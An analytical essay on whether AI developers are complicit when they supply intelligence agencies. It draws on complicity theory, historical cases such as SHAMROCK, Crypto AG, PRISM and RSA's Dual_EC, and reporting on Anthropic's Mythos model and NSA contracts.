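Fabre says that if a government has a duty to spy when lives depend on it, it also has a duty to build the means beforehand. That duty belongs to the government. A state may have a duty to keep an army, but it doesn't follow that every steelmaker must supply it.

Whether a supplier does wrong depends partly on what it contributes to. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution that helps, or could help, cause someone else's wrong. If reading the ministry's messages is right, a developer whose model translated them is not complicit. But developers sell to agencies that run many operations, and Fabre concedes that much of what intelligence agencies do may well be wrong by her own standards.

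*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives their measure of a helper's blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness refers to the main wrong. Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew that she was contributing and knew that the act was wrong. Responsibility appears in both terms, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows which excuses work. A supplier's excuse that it never wanted the wrong to happen removes only the second term.

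When a developer supplies a general-purpose model, its contribution to an operation depends largely on how closely it is involved. The summary treats a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm as a contributor to later misuse, though possibly a blameless one. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are more than complicit, because they commit the wrong with the regime and share full responsibility for it. A developer resembles the researcher if it sells an agency the same model it sells to law firms, but it resembles the consultants if it sends engineers to adapt the model for breaking into a particular ministry.

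Secrecy usually prevents a developer with a classified contract from knowing whose messages the agency is reading, and the model can't work it out either. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* quotes Amodei as saying that a model can't tell whether the data it analyses is American or foreign, or whether customers consented to provide it or the agency bought it "in sketchier ways".

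That ignorance is a weak excuse, because the developer accepted it when it signed the contract. Lepora and Goodin count a helper as complicit if she should have known she was contributing to wrongdoing. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) similarly argues that developers of civilian AI are responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses in conflict, and that they can reduce this responsibility by taking feasible precautions. Anyone who sells to a signals intelligence agency can foresee that it will intercept messages. Although the developer can't examine each operation, it can check the agency's record, legal limits and overseers before it signs.

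A developer may also say that a competitor would sell the agency a similar model. On Lepora and Goodin's account, this reduces the developer's contribution but doesn't eliminate it. They distinguish help that is essential to a wrong from help that is needed for only some ways of committing it. A back-up assassin contributes to a murder plot even if the first assassin succeeds. The excuse also weakens the developer's case for selling, because if a rival's model would do just as well, the agency doesn't need this one to protect the country.

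Shared purpose varies more between companies. A firm that sells spreadsheets to everyone need not share any customer's purpose, but Amodei has written that he wants AI to defend democracies and "defeat our autocratic adversaries". His company shares the agency's purpose, to its credit, if the agency reads the ministry's messages to foresee an attack. If the agency reads them to win a trade negotiation, the company has still contributed, but it doesn't share that aim.

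Complicity can also be the best choice available. Slim's review of *On Complicity and Compromise* cites the book's example of Oskar Schindler, who dealt with the Nazis and contributed to their war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. A supplier to an intelligence agency, in Lepora and Goodin's phrase, "has a case to answer". Governments, developers and their critics have offered four main answers.

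### Serve the government within its law

The US Department of War wants its suppliers to take this position. Amodei says it will contract only with AI companies that accept "any lawful use" of their models. OpenAI accepted similar language, according to Shoker, though it later amended its contract to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

The best argument for this position is that elected governments should decide how much to spy. Voters can remove a government that spies too much or too little, but they can't remove a chief executive. A company that picks which lawful operations to support partly substitutes its own foreign policy for the elected government's. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Shoker, who criticises the companies' policies, also thinks that democracy can't survive on the goodwill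 of rich chief executives.

This argument shows that the government may decide what its agencies do, but not that any particular company must help, since the government can buy elsewhere or build its own tools. It also assumes that voters and legislators can find out what the agencies are doing. Shoker gives two examples of officials exploiting gaps in the law: the Bush administration's memos on torture, and the Obama administration's practice of leaving certain civilians out of its count of drone-strike casualties. The review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds that governments invoke "national security" to cover up embarrassment and incompetence, and warns that groups bound together by secrecy can become corrupt without outsiders noticing. A developer that permits every lawful use depends on government lawyers' interpretation of the law, which it may never see. The position is easiest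 to defend where courts and legislators examine the agencies' work.

### Serve, with fixed exceptions

Anthropic takes this view. Amodei supports "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" but refuses to support mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. In February 2026 he kept both exceptions even though the Department was threatening to remove Anthropic's models from its systems.

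He argues that democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocracies, but that some uses would damage democracy at home. The fear of autocratic rivals is a good reason for a democracy to have capable agencies, though it can't justify every use of them. Making an exception for harmful domestic uses addresses a worry about concentrated state power. Privacy International points out that surveillance used to be limited by how much data governments could process, as well as by law. AI removes the first limit without any vote. Bellaby's theory also supports the exception, since he counts a state that excessively violates people's vital interests as a threat to the political community. He thinks the NSA's mass collection programmes lacked a just cause because they didn't respond to a clear, direct threat, and that there was a just cause for revealing them.

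A company that supplies an agency can also bargain over terms, though the evidence for such influence is mixed. Anthropic kept both uses out of its contracts with the Department until the Department demanded that it allow them. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the researcher Alex Turner describes trying to stop a Pentagon deal from inside Google. He took his case to Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior scientists, and proposed a framework that was never evaluated. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, and then it quietly signed. This is one employee's account, and his failure to persuade his employer doesn't prove that a supplier can't persuade an agency. But it suggests that people on the inside have little influence if they have no power to stop the deal.

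Supporters of full service ask who chose Anthropic to decide on the exceptions. Critics on the other side object that the surveillance exception protects only people in the United States. Privacy International calls the preoccupation with Americans "ridiculous and irresponsible" and expects companies to respect everyone's privacy in every government contract. Fabre's philosophy supports the general point. *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (Gartin, 2023), a review in the CIA's journal, quotes her view that we owe protection to "all human beings wherever they reside in the world".

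Anthropic has a partial defence. A government that can watch its own voters, journalists and opposition can use what it learns to stay in power, which would destroy the democratic control that is supposed to justify the rest of its spying. Spying on a foreign ministry doesn't ordinarily carry that danger. This is a good reason to treat domestic surveillance more strictly, but it doesn't justify leaving foreigners without any protection. The two exceptions also aren't equally fixed. Shoker notes that Amodei objects to autonomous weapons because today's models are unreliable, so his objection could lapse as they improve.

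### Serve only defence

In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed that technology companies act as a neutral "digital Switzerland" that would protect customers everywhere and refuse to help attack them. An AI developer that took this view would find and repair software flaws, warn of intrusions and help agencies secure their own networks, but would not help them break into anyone else's.

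This position puts the most weight on a developer's duties to users in every country. A neighbouring country's diplomats may be using the same chatbot as the agency that wants to read their messages. Privacy International observes that a consumer company would look ridiculous if its privacy policy excluded customers outside America, and asks why the company may then expose those same customers to advanced surveillance. Defensive work mostly avoids this conflict, because it protects the diplomats as well as the agency.

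Defence is hard to define. Reading the ministry's messages to learn of an attack is defensive in purpose but intrusive in method. A developer that judges by method must refuse to help with the operation that is easiest to justify, while one that judges by purpose can approve almost anything, because agencies describe nearly all their work as protecting the country. Shoker advises the public to be wary when companies say their technology isn't for "offensive" use. Google said this in 2018 about the software it supplied to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. A rule based on method is at least possible to check, but a company that adopts one should admit that it will sometimes withhold help from justified spying.

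### Refuse

Privacy International doubts that AI companies will manage to write real limits into their government contracts. If they can't, it says, "maybe they should not be working with them at all". Some employees have taken a stronger stand than their companies. In 2025, after Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, about 300 staff at its London laboratory DeepMind were reportedly seeking union representation. According to Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, a Google director left in June 2026 over the company's new Pentagon contracts and called the decision "unavoidable".

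The resignations continued in October, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind over its existing military contracts rather than speculative fears of an AI apocalypse (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several other workers, some of whom had also resigned, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). These protests concerned military work in general, so they are weaker evidence of what employees think about foreign intelligence.

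The best case for refusal is that secrecy prevents accountability. Someone has to judge whether spying is justified, and the company, the public and the target usually can't. Shoker describes language models, intelligence agencies and conflict zones as black boxes that make one another harder to examine. Privacy International suggests that cloud companies may have hoped to avoid scrutiny by not fully knowing how customers used their services. It cites Microsoft, whose services Israel's Ministry of Defence used to process intercepted communications. Microsoft ended parts of that contract on ethical grounds, but only after the work had been done.

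The best reply follows from Fabre's argument. If a government has a duty to look for a coming attack, then refusing to help can also do harm, because soldiers and civilians may get no warning. One engineer's refusal does little harm to others, because the agency can find another engineer. The same is true of one developer's refusal while its competitors keep selling. But a developer that hopes its competitors will also refuse must defend what would happen if they did. Intelligence agencies in democracies would have to work with weaker models, while autocracies could still order their own companies to help.

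## What happened when earlier technology companies served intelligence agencies?

Since 1945, telegraph carriers, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, telephone companies, internet firms and a seller of security software have secretly served American intelligence. Leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries have shown how these arrangements worked and who bore the consequences when they became public.

### Project SHAMROCK

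During the Second World War, American military censors saw every international telegram. That access was due to end with the war, so in August 1945 the Army sent two representatives to New York to ask the main telegraph companies for copies of foreign governments' messages. The programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, passed to the NSA in 1952 and ran for thirty years in total. The fullest account is the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, from a Senate investigation in 1975 and 1976.

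One of the companies, ITT, at first "very definitely and finally refused". Army representatives then suggested to an ITT vice president that the company would not want to be the only one holding out, and ITT's president agreed to take part if the Attorney General found the plan legal. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The committee found no proof that the Attorney General gave his approval in 1945, but the copying began within weeks.

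In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured ITT and another carrier, RCA, that they would not face prosecution, though he warned that he couldn't bind his successors. The next year his office tried to relax the law against disclosing messages, but gave up rather than have the Senate debate the matter openly. The companies received one more assurance in 1949 and apparently never asked again.

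According to testimony at a Church Committee hearing, the companies understood from the start that the government would take only the messages of foreign intelligence targets. But RCA and ITT handed over most of their international traffic and let the NSA sort it. While the telegrams were on paper tape, there were too many to search by content. In 1963 RCA began storing them on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search them by computer for names on its watch lists. Those lists came to include Americans active in the civil rights and antiwar movements. The change in storage let the NSA use a programme for reading foreign cables to pick out individual Americans, without renegotiating with the companies.

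The companies never asked what the NSA did with the telegrams, and the NSA never told them. In 1968 a vice president of Western Union International came across the NSA's microfilm machine in the company's transmission room. When a colleague asked the courier about it, the courier said he didn't know the basis for the arrangement.

The Defense Secretary ended SHAMROCK in May 1975. The NSA said the program no longer produced valuable intelligence and that the risk of exposure had grown. The companies said they had acted out of patriotism and received nothing in return. Nobody went to prison. Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a secret court to approve this kind of spying inside the United States.

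### Crypto AG

The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to governments, under an agreement they signed in Munich in 1970. CIA officers later called the operation the "intelligence coup of the century", according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020).

Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South*, which draws on leaked CIA and BND histories, traces the relationship to a dinner in Washington in 1951. The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with the American codebreaker William Friedman to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved, and in return he received compensation for lost sales. By 1967 the NSA was designing the machines' inner workings. The machines produced weaker ciphers than the buyers thought they were getting, so an agency that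 knew the design and owned a powerful computer could read the messages, even though the machines contained no secret transmitter and did not give away their keys.

More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's machines, and the intelligence gains were large. By the early 1980s, the company's customers were the source of over half the intelligence collected by the NSA group that covered most of the world outside the Soviet bloc and Asia. American negotiators could read Egypt's messages to other Arab states during the 1978 Camp David peace talks. The NSA's director during the Iran hostage crisis recalled that the agency could answer about 85 percent of President Carter's questions about Tehran's thinking. These histories call for some caution because retired officers wrote them partly to celebrate the operation. But the two services disagreed about much else, so Dover and Aldrich reasonably give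 weight to the points on which the services agree.

Through the same access, the US and West German governments learned how Argentina's military junta was treating its opponents. The junta persecuted more than 30,000 of them. Soviet codebreakers also exploited the deliberate weakness, and they read the Greek ambassador's cables during the Lebanon crisis of the 1980s.

Most of Crypto AG's staff did not know who owned the company. In 1977 it fired an engineer who had gone to Damascus and fixed the flaws that Syria was complaining about. In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. The BND paid his million-dollar bail, and Crypto AG then fired him. He went to the press, and by 1996 Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia had cancelled or suspended their contracts. The BND sold its share to the CIA, which kept the company until 2018.

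Crypto AG's ownership by foreign intelligence agencies became fully public in February 2020. That November, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel) reported its findings in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the ownership since 1993 and later exploited the firm's weak ciphers itself, with American consent. The delegation found this joint use lawful but objected that no defence minister before the one then in office had learned of it.

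By then the people who had run the operation had left. Crypto International, a successor firm under new Swedish owners, dismissed 70 employees after the government stopped considering its export applications, according to Swissinfo's *Crypto International confirms mass job losses*. GPDel thought the government had no legal grounds for suspending the firm's general licences, but a court dismissed the successor companies' appeals without considering their merits, according to the Federal Administrative Court's *Crypto Affair* (2020).

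### AT&T after September 11

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush ordered the NSA to intercept some communications of people in the United States without the court orders that a 1978 law required. Telephone companies gave the NSA access. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. According to Democracy Now!, which interviewed Mark Klein, an AT&T technician for 22 years, he produced internal documents a few months later about a secret room in the company's San Francisco office that connected the NSA to AT&T's fibre-optic internet cables.

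Customers filed dozens of lawsuits. In 2008, Congress ended those against the companies by granting them immunity for their past actions. If the Attorney General certified that a company had helped at the government's request in connection with terrorism, the court would dismiss the case (Justia, *McMurray, et al. v. Verizon Communications Inc., et al*, 2011). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the immunity in *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011), which disposed of 33 actions. The judges noted that Congress had left customers free to sue the government.

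AT&T's customers could still sue the government, but they never got a judgment on whether the surveillance programme was legal. A trial judge dismissed the main suit in 2010, ruling that the plaintiffs couldn't show that the surveillance had affected them personally, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. The appeals court revived the suit on the same day that it upheld the companies' immunity. The government then argued that the evidence was a state secret, the courts agreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

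AT&T itself did well. In documents made public in 2015, the NSA praised the company's "extreme willingness to help", as quoted in Scientific American's *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"*. AT&T had helped the agency monitor internet traffic at the United Nations headquarters, which was an AT&T customer. The agency reminded its staff to be polite on visits because "this is a partnership, not a contractual relationship", according to DW's *AT&T 'key partner in NSA spying'* (2015). Qwest, a rival carrier, reportedly refused to hand over call records without a court's approval, so the companies probably had more choice than AT&T's defenders suggested.

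### PRISM and the price of exposure

The internet companies in PRISM had much less choice. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave reporters slides about a programme that obtained messages from Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, Apple and others. One slide described collection "directly from the servers", which the companies denied. According to a later official description, which supports their denial, the government named a foreign target's account and the company had to hand over its contents. The legal authority was Section 702, which Congress passed in the same 2008 act that gave the telephone companies immunity. Yahoo had challenged an earlier version of the law before the secret court and lost, after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Snowden's documents also showed that the NSA and GCHQ were tapping the private links between Google's and Yahoo's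 data centres abroad, even though both companies were cooperating with PRISM.

The programme had intelligence value. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, examined Section 702 in 2014 and reported that more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information collected under it. The board's favourable judgement is more credible because it had found no comparable benefit from the NSA's bulk collection of American telephone records.

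Analysts soon tried to estimate what the disclosures would cost American business. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that US cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. It used projections of the world cloud market and assumed that American firms would lose 10 percent of their foreign business in the low case and 20 percent in the high one. The 10 percent figure came from a survey in which about a tenth of some 200 foreign respondents said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. The research firm Forrester suggested that the loss could reach $180 billion if other computing services suffered and American customers also moved their data abroad.

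These estimates multiplied guesses about market share by forecasts of market size, and customers didn't leave in the numbers predicted. Amazon's cloud revenue roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2016. European providers' share of their own market fell from 27 percent in 2017 to 13 percent in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group. Forrester later concluded that the damage was smaller than it had feared. The companies may still have lost some business, since they might otherwise have grown faster, but their growth rules out the worst forecasts.

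The identifiable losses often fell on firms outside PRISM. The German government ended a contract with Verizon in 2014. Brazil chose Sweden's Saab over Boeing for a $4.5 billion fighter contract, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA had ruined the Americans' chances. The network equipment maker Cisco reported falling orders in China. Foreign buyers seem to have reacted to the seller's nationality, regardless of what the seller had done.

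The legal consequences in Europe came more slowly. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook's transfers exposed his data to the NSA, and in October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement under which more than 4,000 American companies received European data. In a second case, in July 2020, it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, because American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court. Companies could still transfer data under standard contracts, but only if they checked that foreign surveillance law didn't override the contracts' protections.

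In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's parent, Meta, €1.2 billion for relying on those contracts while it was exposed to orders it could not legally refuse. A third transfer agreement took effect that July, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025.

### RSA and Dual_EC

Encryption depends on random numbers, because an eavesdropper who can predict them can work out the keys. RSA, an American security company, sold a toolkit that other firms built into their products. From 2004, the toolkit's default random number generator was Dual_EC, which the NSA had promoted.

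The generator uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, and working backwards to find the number is meant to be infeasible. At each step the generator takes a secret number *r*, publishes most of the horizontal coordinate of *rQ* as its "random" output, and uses the coordinate of *rP* as its next internal state. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person sees the output, tries the 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, and so recovers *rQ*. Multiplying it by *d* gives

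*d*(*rQ*) = *r*(*dQ*) = *rP*

which reveals the next state and every later output. To everybody else the numbers still look random.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, warned publicly in 2007 that Dual_EC could contain a back door, but RSA kept it as its default until September 2013, when reports based on Snowden's documents pointed to an NSA back door. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under the contract that made Dual_EC the default. RSA denied that it had ever meant to weaken its products. Even if that is true, RSA had six years to act on a published warning. A few speakers boycotted its annual conference, but RSA otherwise suffered little.

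Intruders can take over such a weakness, as they did at Juniper Networks, which used Dual_EC in its firewalls with a different *Q*. In 2012 they broke into Juniper's code and substituted their own *Q*, which let them decrypt traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect. Juniper discovered this only in 2015.

### What the cases have in common

| Company | Could it see the use? | Did the law stop abuse? | Who bore the cost on exposure? |
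|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph carriers | No, and they didn't ask | No. Congress acted three years after the programme ended | Hardly anyone at the companies |
| Crypto AG | A few insiders could | No. Swiss law allowed the joint operation | A salesman, the successor's staff and the customers |
| AT&T | It knew what it copied, but probably not what the NSA kept | No. Congress ended the lawsuits | Customers, who got no remedy |
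| PRISM companies | They saw which accounts, without the reasons | Partly. A court supervised the programme in secret | Other American exporters, and later Meta |
| RSA | It could have tested the product | No | Users of the weakened software |

Judging by these companies' history, a developer has little commercial reason to refuse. Most of them prospered, and the government protected the one that faced the most lawsuits. Crypto AG is the exception, probably because its customers were governments that bought only secrecy from it. But the executives who agreed to cooperate were rarely the people harmed, so a company's finances are a poor measure of the harm.

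Government assurances protected the companies much better than they protected the public. Forrestal could promise the carriers that they would escape prosecution, but nobody checked what the NSA did with the telegrams. A developer with a written government assurance that its contract is lawful has roughly the protection ITT had in 1947. PRISM had firmer rules, and the companies at least knew which accounts' data they were handing over. A developer whose model runs on a classified network may know less about how it is used, and so may a cloud provider, as with Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200.

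Developers are in a better position than carriers in one respect. A carrier betrays its own customers when it copies their messages for an agency, but a developer can sell an agency a model without handing over anybody's chats, because the agency brings its own data. A closer parallel to Crypto AG or RSA would be a developer that secretly altered the models it sold abroad so that an agency could read or steer what foreign customers did with them. Juniper's experience gives even someone who trusts the agency a practical reason to oppose this, since an enemy may find the same way in.

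AI is the more serious case in another respect, because it can read the messages an agency collects. The telegraph companies supplied only the messages, and in SHAMROCK's later years NSA analysts had to review about 150,000 a month themselves. By automating that work, an AI developer helps remove the practical limit on surveillance that Privacy International described.

A model that refuses some requests gives its developer a means of control that the carriers lacked, as long as the agency can't remove the refusals. But developers have less bargaining power than AT&T had, because AT&T owned the cables the NSA needed.

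## What have AI developers agreed to do for intelligence agencies?

AI developers have announced much of their work for intelligence agencies, unlike the telegraph carriers, which kept their work for the NSA secret for thirty years. A lawsuit has also forced the Pentagon to release parts of the developers' contracts. These documents mostly describe more limited kinds of help, such as office work and analysis. Almost everything the public knows about developers helping agencies break into foreign networks comes from anonymous sources.

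### Anthropic's exception for intelligence analysis

In 2024 Anthropic offered its models Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet on the marketplace that Amazon's cloud division runs for US intelligence agencies. It introduced its exception for foreign intelligence analysis, on the third rung of the ladder, at the same time.

Anthropic restricted the exception to models at AI Safety Level 2, its grade for models without seriously dangerous abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter Level 3 safeguards, so the exception as first published did not cover its most capable model.

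A month later Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for national security customers. It said the models refused less often when handling classified material and were better at reading intelligence documents and the languages agencies care about. This is the fourth rung, a model adapted to the customer. Anthropic said agencies working at the highest levels of classification were already using the models, but it didn't name the agencies.

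Some of this work reaches the government through another company. According to The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), Anthropic has worked with the Pentagon since 2024 as a subcontractor of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. A subcontractor is one step further from the analysts who use its model and usually knows less about their reasons for using it.

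Early in 2026, while negotiating a new Pentagon contract, Anthropic offered to go further into signals intelligence by letting the NSA use its models on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, The Decoder reported. In return, it wanted a binding guarantee from the Pentagon that the models would not be used on unclassified commercial data about Americans. The Pentagon refused. The offer suggests that Anthropic did not object in principle to the NSA using its models to read intercepted messages, but worried that an agency could use purchased records to assemble profiles of Americans.

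### Mythos and the NSA

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of the model's skill at breaking into computers. Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write the code to exploit them. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) gives one of Anthropic's examples, a complete attack on a complex Linux system that took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

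Anthropic at first gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help them find and repair flaws in their own systems. It named only 12 of them. In Axios' *Scoop*, published that April, two unnamed sources said that the NSA was using the model, and one of them said that the agency was among the organisations Anthropic hadn't named. Axios couldn't establish what the NSA was doing with the model, but most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems.

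The NSA reportedly began that way too. According to *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026), the agency tried Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's products, and then began to explore offensive uses. The work on Microsoft's products could serve either defence or attack, because American and foreign governments both use them. Neither the NSA nor Microsoft has said whether the agency told the company what it found.

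The defensive work is better documented, since a senator has spoken about it on the record. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told a Senate hearing on June 11 that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems", citing General Rudd, the head of the NSA. An unnamed official gave a more modest account in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), saying that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the systems together and that Mythos found certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The official's version is probably more accurate because Warner's was secondhand, though an official has reason to play down a weakness in secret networks. Either way, the owner of the systems had agreed to the test, so it is the least controversial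 form of the fifth rung.

In the same month the *Financial Times* reported, in a story summarised by Paganini, that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. They did not make clear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and customised the software. Curry writes that the engineers were showing NSA staff how to use Mythos and building custom applications. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the story.

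Dozens of outlets repeated the story, but this adds no evidence to the original reporting. It is now fairly well established that the NSA uses Mythos, because Axios, the *Financial Times* and the *New York Times* have each reported it from their own sources. The evidence for the presence of six engineers is much thinner, and their role in live operations is unknown. Even if they only build tools for the NSA's hackers, they resemble the consultants in Lepora and Goodin's example more than the researcher who improves an algorithm, because they would be fitting the model to one customer's purpose and would have a good idea of what that purpose was.

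A person close to Anthropic defended the arrangement to the *Financial Times*, saying "the best way to build a good defence is to build a good attack". People who attack networks do learn how to protect them, but Anthropic could learn this by attacking American systems with permission, as it did in the tests that Warner described. To justify break-ins abroad, it needs to argue separately that the NSA's foreign targets are legitimate.

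### An unpublished contract

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk early in 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it needed an exemption to keep using Anthropic's models. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved one, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The two sides were finalising a contract that barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the phrase "any lawful use", over which earlier talks had failed. The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies.

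Part of the reason was a shortage of chips. The newest models from OpenAI and others need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the intelligence agencies didn't have enough of on their classified networks. Mythos could run on older chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which carried the *New York Times* report in May, said the White House had requested $9 billion to ease the shortage, and that AI was especially valuable to the agencies for finding intercepts that analysts had missed. If Mythos was the only short-term choice, Anthropic couldn't say at the time that a competitor would have supplied the NSA anyway. The shortage also gave the company unusual bargaining power, which may explain why it got terms from the NSA that the rest of the Pentagon had refused. That bargaining power will shrink as the new chips arrive.

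It is unclear whether the parties ever signed the contract. After parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to selected organisations by the end of the month, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026).

*U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a *New York Times* account published in The Philadelphia Inquirer in August, gives more detail but doesn't mention a signed contract. Officials told the *Times* that the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the US military's defences and looking for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials also described tests of whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign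 networks, but none described a completed break-in. One official who had recently left the government said that stopping the use of Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

In August a federal judge overturned one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, but in September an appeals court upheld another made under a different law, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). The NSA's access therefore still appears to depend on an exemption that the government could withdraw.

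### Does the later work fit the earlier wording?

The exception Anthropic published in 2024 doesn't cover looking for weaknesses in Iran's networks. It covered analysis, but breaking into a network is a way of collecting information. The exception also kept the ban on malicious cyber operations and applied only to Level 2 models.

Anthropic's usage policy forbids breaking into computers without the owner's authorisation, and Iran has not authorised the NSA to break into its computers. Anthropic could argue that "malicious" describes only operations by criminals or hostile states, not NSA operations that are lawful under American law. The word can be read that way, but the exception would still permit only analysis.

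This doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its own rules, because its usage policy allows other exceptions for government customers and the company never promised to publish them. Amodei mentioned "cyber operations" in February 2026 among the things that national security agencies do with Claude, so the company didn't hide the change of direction. A later, unpublished exception most likely covers the NSA's use of Mythos. If so, anyone relying on the 2024 announcement to learn what Anthropic does for intelligence agencies would now be badly misinformed.

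The Decoder suggests that Anthropic probably sees no conflict with its values, because its demands to the Pentagon were always about protecting American citizens. That would make the company consistent about its two fixed exceptions, but it doesn't explain why a model too dangerous for an ordinary security researcher is safe with an agency whose work includes breaking into computers. Anthropic would presumably answer that the NSA has lawful authority and overseers, though Paganini notes that nobody has confirmed what legal framework or congressional oversight applies to this arrangement.

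By August, the Pentagon no longer allowed its staff to use Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code, and it had removed Anthropic's tools from Maven, the system that analyses intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes. The Pentagon had thus stopped the uses that Anthropic announced in 2024, but the NSA kept using Anthropic's technology in a way that the company has never publicly explained.

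### What the Pentagon bought in July 2025

Anthropic's competitors have worked with the same department under similar terms. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which buys AI for the armed forces, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The office didn't say how much it expected to spend.

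The companies were to build prototypes, some for systems already in use. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to 'Support US Warfighters'* lists Maven among those systems. The official announcement gave little detail about what the companies' staff would do, so The Intercept sued for the contracts with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In September 2026, The Intercept published what it had received, with many passages blacked out.

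Under all four contracts, Biddle reported, the companies and the Pentagon exchange information. The companies tell the Pentagon how well their models perform, comment on its plans for adopting AI and forecast the risks of future models. Google was also to brief officials on how adversaries use AI, in classified sessions if necessary, much like the warnings about hackers on the ladder's first rung. In return, the companies may receive data for testing their models and "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats". The Pentagon hoped this exchange would help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

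These terms weaken the excuse that a developer can't know what its customer is doing. A company whose staff attend briefings on missions and threats knows much more than one that sells software by subscription. But even a briefed company may know nothing about a particular operation. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

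Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the risk forecasts in particular. She told Biddle that a company reporting on the dangers of its own product has a conflict of interest, and that developers tend to emphasise risks that suit them, such as an arms race. Her criticism also applies to the adoption advice, because a supplier that advises its customer on how much AI to use has an interest in the answer. But the Pentagon needs information that only the developers have, and it could deal with the conflict by having independent experts check what they say.

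The contracts reveal little about the developers' intelligence work. They cover prototypes for the armed forces as a whole, and "intelligence analysis" could mean an army unit studying drone footage or the NSA reading intercepted messages. The Pentagon later added items to the contracts and blacked out their descriptions.

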